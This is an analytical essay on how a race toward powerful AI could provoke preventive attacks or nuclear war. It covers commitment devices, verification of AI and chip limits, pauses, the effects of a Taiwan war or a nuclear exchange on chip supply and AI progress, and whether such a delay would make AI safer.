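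Spending money on a gesture of goodwill is a poor signal of restraint. Suppose country A would lose 20 if country B launched a preventive attack, and dominating B later would be worth 50 to an aggressive government in A but nothing to a restrained one. If a gesture were certain to prevent the attack, a restrained government would pay up to 20 for it, while an aggressive one would pay up to 70 because the gesture would also preserve its chance to dominate B. B therefore can't tell from the payment that A's government is restrained.

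A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If A would lose a deposit of 60 by trampling B, even an aggressive government would do better to keep its word. Public promises work similarly, since a leader who breaks one may lose votes and allies. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might have little power left to punish the United States.

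Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back a promise by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. The chips would serve as a deposit, which the host country could seize or destroy if the United States broke its promise. Nobody would have to decide when to return the deposit, because the chips could stay there indefinitely. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host country and its rival at the same time.

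The deposit might still be too small. If powerful AI makes an economy ten times larger, losing chips that seem very valuable today may matter little. A government's intentions may also change. A new president might not feel bound by an old promise, and the same president might think differently once victory looked easy. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem and the second the type shift problem.

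The United States could try to remove the option of trampling. It could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, or a system that automatically destroys or locks important American assets if it detects an American first strike. With the second system, a false alarm would make the United States damage itself. Patell and Guest describe both ideas as speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such measures today.

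Their more practical ideas include appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. Congress would have to word such a law carefully. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it would not have covered a disarming cyberattack, which an AI might carry out in an hour without soldiers.

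None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain it was about to be trampled, but real governments are less certain. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, an even chance that A will get one if it is, and an even chance that A would then use it to trample B. B's overall chance of being trampled is then 12.5 per cent. B's leaders value their survival at 50, and a raid on A's data centres would carry a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear war in which they would lose 100. If the raid would prevent the trampling and had no other downside, it would make sense only when the chance of being trampled was above 10 per cent. Measures that persuaded B that A was only 20 per cent likely to abuse its advantage would cut that chance to 5 per cent, and B would have no reason to attack.

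The best argument for weak measures seems to be that they might make an attack not worth the risk, even if they can't create complete trust. But they could also backfire. For example, a new American law on AI-designed superweapons might convince China that such weapons were nearly ready.

### Resilience without anyone's agreement

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that doesn't depend on trust. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the AI race or slow it down.

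This has a large practical advantage over a treaty, because the United States could begin at once and wouldn't need to inspect anyone. It would also make a preventive attack less useful. But resilience reassures the country that has it more than it reassures a rival. If A's data centres could survive any attack and A's defences could stop B's newest weapons, B might think A was preparing to dominate it, much as Russia and China see American missile defence as a threat. The strategy would be more stabilising if B adopted it too. B's leaders would worry less about falling behind in AI if they were confident that their submarines and command networks could survive whatever A invented.

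### Sharing power and using AI as an inspector

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that the leading state should offer rivals a share of the power that comes from AI, not only the wealth. Many governments value power for its own sake, so they may reject a deal that makes them rich but irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt wants countries to start work on such deals early, because a takeoff may leave too little time to settle what is fair.

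In the earlier model of preventive attack, B attacked when A's chance of winning was about to rise from 50 to 95 per cent and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stake by fighting. B would stop wanting to attack if A shared enough technology to keep its own chance of winning below about 73 per cent. A would still be much stronger than B, but it would have to hand over technology that B could use in a war, and few governments do that willingly.

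AI could also help states keep agreements. An AI inspector might examine everything in a state's data centres and tell the other side only whether the state had broken a rule. This could reassure the other side without exposing the state's secrets, whereas a human inspector could remember a design and describe it at home. An AI could similarly help two governments find a bargain without revealing to each other how much they would concede. Cotton-Barratt thinks an AI judge that both sides trusted might even enforce a treaty.

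The obstacle is that both sides would have to trust the AI. A would fear that the inspector was secretly sending information to B, while B would fear that A had tampered with it or hidden some data centres from it. Enforcement is even harder, because an AI judge would need control over something valuable enough to punish a very powerful state. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the world is far from being able to trust such systems, but thinks faster work on them could shorten the most dangerous period.

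### Does a leader have a reason to bind itself?

Self-interest gives a leading state a fairly strong reason to show restraint while its rivals can still retaliate. In the earlier example, A valued a change of government in B at 1 and a nuclear war at −100. A should therefore give up the option of overthrowing B's government if giving it up lowers the chance of nuclear war by more than one percentage point. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even when this made them less suited to winning a war.

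A's reason to keep a promise weakens as its lead grows. If A could reduce its losses in a war from 100 to 1, it would have little to fear from B and much less to gain from keeping its word. A therefore has to bind itself early, in a way that it can't undo later. At that stage, many officials will doubt that a decisive lead is coming, and others will want to keep their options open because they hope to get one.

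Recent American decisions aren't encouraging. Trump refused Putin's offer to keep limits that the United States had observed for 15 years, because he wanted China included. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their technological lead. Washington had also just further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. A president could still agree to keep humans in charge of military AI, because that promise wouldn't narrow the American lead.

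### Checking limits on software

New START was fairly easy to verify because inspectors could count missiles. Patell and Guest explain that a limit on dangerous AI would be much harder to verify. A rival would have to confirm that the known systems couldn't help with trampling, or would refuse to, and that there were no secret systems.

Neither check is possible at present. Developers can't reliably make a model refuse harmful requests, and anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. Even a harmless model might help build a dangerous successor or discover a technology with military uses. A government could inspect a model thoroughly and still know little about what its rival would have a year later.

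Counting chips is more promising, because they are physical objects and large data centres use a lot of electricity, but small errors in the count matter. Suppose a country has 5 million AI chips and a treaty forbids training runs that use more than 100,000. Inspectors who lost track of 2 per cent of the chips would miss enough for a secret run at the limit. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed each year, then after three years the same run would need only 12,500 chips, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Inspections would have to become increasingly strict to keep the treaty as effective as it was at the start. Locks built into the chips could help, though their designers say the technology may take several years to develop.

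Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggest the more modest aim of making military AI look different from civilian AI. Leading governments and companies would form an "AI cartel" whose rules could, for example, require separate hardware or a watermark. Companies might join because only members could sell to governments. The rules might stop a government from mistaking a rival's customer-service system for a weapon, though they wouldn't limit what military AI could do. They would be least reliable when a government was determined to hide a military project inside a civilian one, which is the most dangerous case.

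A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches is just as hard to verify, but it may need less verification because most leaders don't want to give up control of their own weapons and so have little reason to cheat. A state that feared losing its leaders in the first few minutes of a war would have more reason to cheat. The best way to get that state to keep its promise may be to leave its ability to retaliate secure.

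### Going faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. Faster progress would shorten that period. She also expects AGI to help governments foresee the consequences of their actions by simulating, for example, how a rival might respond to a blockade. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they might agree more often about which moves were too dangerous.

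Kreps's argument depends on a fairly open race, in which governments can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each project uses. METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic provided some openness of this kind. Kreps admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress and its rival does not.

Shortening the dangerous period from ten years to three would reduce the total risk only if the yearly risk rose by less than a factor of about 3.3. Miles Brundage, another contributor, gives reasons to think that moving faster could raise the yearly risk a lot. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners, and that outside testers now get days or weeks to examine a model that a company might once have held back for months. Military projects under the same pressure could make far more serious mistakes.

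Openness could also reveal that one side was about to win, and a state that had been unsure whether it was in danger might then launch a preventive attack. Kreps's argument is therefore more convincing the smaller the gap between the leading states.

### Pausing

Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would reduce the risk of war, though he finds it hard to say what would bring one about. He is less sure about a temporary pause, because some states might continue in secret and progress might be more explosive when the pause ended.

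In the model of preventive attack, the same total shift in power is much more dangerous if it happens suddenly. If A's chance of winning rose by 5 percentage points a year, B would attack only if a war cost each side less than 1 per cent of the stake. Suppose both countries then stopped training new models for four years, but A kept buying chips and designing better algorithms. If all the delayed progress arrived in the first year after the pause, A's chance would jump by 20 points, and B would attack if a war cost each side less than 8 per cent of the stake.

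A pause in AI training would work better if it also covered chips and research, or if training resumed gradually under agreed limits. Even without those conditions, it could help if threatened states used the time to protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A one-year pause might be long enough for a country to build decoys for its missile trucks, but not to build quieter submarines.

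A pause could also give diplomats time to negotiate. In April 2009 the American and Russian presidents agreed to begin talks on New START, and the treaty took effect 22 months later. Their countries had decades of experience negotiating such treaties and were limiting weapons they knew how to count. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after the Shenzhen summit. Even if talks on AI began at the summit and led to a treaty as quickly as those on New START, it would probably take effect too late without a pause of at least six months. The three governments haven't yet named anyone to conduct the talks.

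## What a nuclear war would do to AI development

If deterrence fails before governments reach an agreement, the effect on AI development will depend on the scale of the war. A single warhead fired at a fleet would leave every chip plant and data centre standing, while a full exchange between the United States and Russia could wreck the cities, power grids and companies behind most AI research. Very little has been written about what would happen to AI afterwards, so most of the reasoning has to start from what AI development needs and where those things are.

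### What would survive

A war would erase little of what people know about AI. Researchers have published the basic methods for training large models, and companies have released the weights of many capable ones, which people all over the world have downloaded. Secret models could survive as backup copies. Skills that engineers have never written down would be easier to lose.

Many chips would survive too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have as much computing power as 15 million Nvidia H100s, the chips analysts use as a unit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the estimate to January 2026 and reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. Even if only 1 per cent survived, they would equal 150,000 H100s and could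 run on a small power station producing about 100 megawatts.

Without new chips, this stock would slowly shrink. If 10 per cent of it failed each year, 59 per cent would be left after five years and 35 per cent after ten. In a peaceful world where the stock doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. The war would therefore leave the world with about one fifty-fourth of the chips it would otherwise have had by then.

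Better algorithms could make up for some of the loss by getting the same results from fewer chips. The table uses invented rates to show how long the world's effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would take to reach ten times its present level.

| Situation | Stock of chips | Chips needed for a given result | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | Doubles every year | Halve every year | 1.7 |
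| No new chips, research unharmed | Falls 10% a year | Halve every year | 3.9 |
| No new chips, research badly slowed | Falls 10% a year | Halve every three years | 18 |

The delay therefore depends heavily on whether research continues, which requires chips for experiments. It also depends on when the war happens. If AGI needed only twice today's effective computing power, the three waits would be six months, 14 months and five and a half years. A war late in an AI takeoff might hardly delay AGI.

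### One or a few detonations

A limited nuclear attack would probably not destroy anything AI depends on, unless a weapon hit a chip-making district or exploded high enough to damage electronics across a whole country. The attack would do more harm by disrupting finance and trade. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, includes a single detonation among its four scenarios and warns that a local shock could spread through supply chains, financial systems and communication networks. AI companies borrow and raise money to build data centres years before they earn it back, so a financial panic could halt construction thousands of kilometres from the explosion.

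Governments might then replace the private investors. American military spending roughly tripled during the Korean War, even though nobody used a nuclear weapon. If government spending on AI rose in a similar way, development might not slow down much, but generals would have more say in what companies built.

The shock could also make governments more cautious. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But both countries had come through the crisis unharmed, and a government that had just lost a fleet or a city might be much less willing to negotiate.

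### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips even if no nuclear weapons were used. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC's share of the whole market for chips made to other companies' designs reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

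TSMC's plants might stop even if nobody bombed them. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said nobody could control TSMC by force because it relies on constant deliveries of materials, spare parts and software from Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had a commercial reason to play down the danger of an invasion, but Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, made a similar point to Fortune (2023) about every chip plant in Taiwan.

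Plants elsewhere depend on many of the same suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA are the main sellers of chip design software. Japanese companies are major suppliers of silicon wafers and of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest patterns.

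If the war spread to American bases in Japan, chip plants in Arizona and South Korea could run short of Japanese materials. Suppose a plant needs 20 suppliers that it can't replace, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of staying in business. The chance that all 20 survive is only 12 per cent. In practice the plant would have some stocks and could find some substitutes, but probably not for everything.

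Production is slowly spreading beyond Taiwan. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, before TSMC did. But these were processors for laptops and phones, and neither company has shown it could replace TSMC's output of AI chips. TSMC also plans to invest about $17 billion to make advanced chips in Kumamoto, Japan, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). That would help if China blockaded Taiwan, but less if the fighting reached Japan.

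Estimates of how long the disruption would last vary widely. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a forum discussion's estimate that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. If 10 per cent of working chips failed each year and none were replaced, 84 per cent of today's stock would be left after 20 months and 21 per cent after 15 years. The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a company could match TSMC's technology long before matching its output.

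Nuclear weapons would make recovery slower mainly by killing people. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few of them have. In a conventional war, many engineers could escape and work elsewhere, but they would have much less chance of surviving a nuclear attack on the science parks where they work. China would also gain little from capturing the ruins, and according to the essay, it probably could not win the engineers' cooperation even if it captured them alive.

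It is harder to predict who would lead in AI after the war. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the United States would start with a large advantage in installed chips. According to the essay, the United States would likely stop selling chips to China and rely on Intel and on TSMC's plant in Arizona. China's own chips are worse, but a war would probably disrupt their production less.

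Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power and China has 10, and a tenth of each country's stock fails every year. If the United States makes no new chips while China adds 5 units a year, China overtakes it in the eighth year. If American plants could also make 5 units a year, China would not catch up at that rate. The American lead would be safe for several years and then depend on factories that the United States hasn't finished building.

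A blockade that ended in a deal could even speed up Chinese AI development. The essay suggests that the United States might loosen its export controls, or give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, as part of a settlement. Whether the United States agreed would depend on how important its leaders thought AI was.

### A full exchange

A full exchange would damage nearly everything AI development depends on at once. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Google and other American companies together have 71 per cent, but some of their data centres are abroad, so an attack on the United States could destroy less than that share. An attack could disable data centres without hitting them, because they need a working grid, cooling, spare parts and staff, and a large transformer can take more than a year to replace even in peacetime. Many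 leading researchers also live in a few places that would be likely targets, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Beijing.

Countries outside the war would keep their data centres and could go on using AI. A server with eight advanced chips can run a large published model on about 10 kilowatts, which a diesel generator can supply. Training a better model is much harder because it takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. A country with one large data centre and a reliable power station might manage it, but it couldn't easily replace the chips as they failed.

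### Soot and famine

Those countries might be unable to keep AI research going if their harvests failed. According to the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear explosions over cities can start fires so intense that they lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which keeps it aloft while it spreads around the world, and the ground below turns colder and darker.

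In 2022, a team led from Rutgers University used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food and would give people half of the grain now fed to livestock.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
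| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. After that last war, calories from the main crops would fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. The severity of famine after the smaller wars would depend heavily on politics. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared the food equally around the world, but they would be unlikely to do this just after a nuclear war.

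Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found far less cooling in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated the smallest of these wars in more detail, from the fireballs to the spread of the fires. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather removes it fairly quickly. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot higher up, they got cooling similar to that in earlier studies.

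The two sides therefore mostly agree about what soot does once it is high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bombed city would have. A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, suggests that both could be right about different cities. ZME Science reports that the study found 1 to 1.5 degrees Celsius of cooling if dense city centres burned, but little or none if suburbs burned.

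Reisner and colleagues modelled only 100 small weapons, so their result is weak evidence about a war with thousands of larger ones. The estimate of 5.3 billion people starving, though, may assume too many weapons. The National Academies' review finds that countries are more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, more than in the scenario in which 2.5 billion people starve. But many of the warheads in a real war would hit missile silos in open country, where much less would burn than in cities.

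The review did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and is especially large for fires and human responses. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) adds that the dispute has long divided university scientists from those at the weapons laboratories, which have an interest in keeping nuclear attack a credible option. That is a reason to check the Los Alamos model independently, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

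For AI, the dispute matters most in countries that no missile hits. If Los Alamos is right, a country outside the war could lose much of its trade but still feed its engineers. If the Rutgers group is right, the country might have to move people and electricity from data centres to farms. The loss of food would depend heavily on latitude. The Rutgers group found that with 27 million tonnes of soot, food calories would fall by 30 to 86 per cent in the United States, China and the other northern nuclear powers, but by less than 10 per cent in India, not counting any damage from the fighting itself. India has many software engineers, so if it stayed out of such a war it might become one of the leading countries in AI. Australia would also have food, but would probably have many refugees to feed.

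### Recovery or extinction

Even the worst of these estimates falls short of human extinction. The model uses a world population of 6.7 billion, so subtracting 5.3 billion famine deaths and 360 million direct deaths leaves about a billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 1800. More might die in the third and fourth years, when harvests would be at their lowest, and the model leaves out fallout and disease. But it also leaves out ways survivors would adapt, and places such as New Zealand would suffer less.

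Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as any connected events that kill at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They note that writers disagree about the boundary between global catastrophe and existential risk. A war that killed five billion people would exceed their threshold thousands of times over, yet the survivors could still rebuild.

Nobody knows how long the survivors would take to make advanced chips again. It took 75 years to get from the first transistor in 1947 to the H100 in 2022. Survivors would have textbooks, working examples and perhaps AI models to advise them, which should speed up the work. But they would also have far fewer people to spare for such specialised work, and a chip plant needs a large market to pay for it. A delay of several decades seems possible in the worst case, but it might be only a few years if the fires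 produced little soot and some industrial countries stayed out of the war.

### Would the delay make AI safer?

A nuclear war that destroyed the chip plants would delay advanced AI. Some people who fear the technology value almost any delay, because it gives researchers more time to learn how to control it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues in its short closing note that this delay would not help, because frightened survivors would probably rush to develop AI with less care.

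Cotton-Barratt's claim that most technology would survive is convincing for knowledge and for many installed chips. It is weaker for the ability to make new chips, which depends on hundreds of suppliers working at the same time. His claim about fear has some support from history. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, and after the war both superpowers recruited German rocket engineers. In 1946, a year after the deadliest war in history ended, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and went on building its own bomb, and the two countries entered an arms race.

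But the United States came out of that war with its factories intact. After a full exchange, neither side would have the money or electricity for a large AI project, even if it wanted one. A rush is much more likely after a limited attack or a war over Taiwan, which would frighten governments but leave most of their data centres running and delay AI the least.

The essay on Taiwan describes how such a rush might look. If American or Chinese leaders came to believe in AGI during the war, they might attack each other's chip plants and data centres, start secret crash programmes and assassinate researchers. This would leave little room for safety research or cooperation. However, the sabotage might be severe enough to delay AGI significantly. The essay describes these ideas as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling.

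A delay makes AI safer only if safety research continues during it. Suppose AGI would arrive in four years without a war and in ten years with one. Safety researchers would get more done before AGI in the war case only if they averaged more than 40 per cent of their peacetime pace. They need the same chips and models as other researchers, and a government at war would probably reserve these for its armed forces. The delay could also end suddenly. If people improved algorithms while chips were scarce, AI might advance quickly once new chip plants opened, as it might after a temporary pause.

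War could still make AI safer. It might leave one country so far ahead that it no longer felt any need to hurry, or horror at the war might persuade the survivors to accept inspections they had refused before. Both outcomes are as conjectural as the rush, and nobody has worked out how likely any of the three is.

Even if a nuclear war made AI safer, the deaths it caused would outweigh a modest gain. The Rutgers group estimates that a full exchange would directly kill about 5 per cent of the world's people. Counting only people alive today, the war would have to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about five percentage points to save lives on balance. If the famine estimate is also right, the war would kill about 85 per cent of people, and the reduction would have to exceed about 85 points. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might accept a smaller reduction,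 but would first need good evidence that the war would reduce the risk from AI at all.
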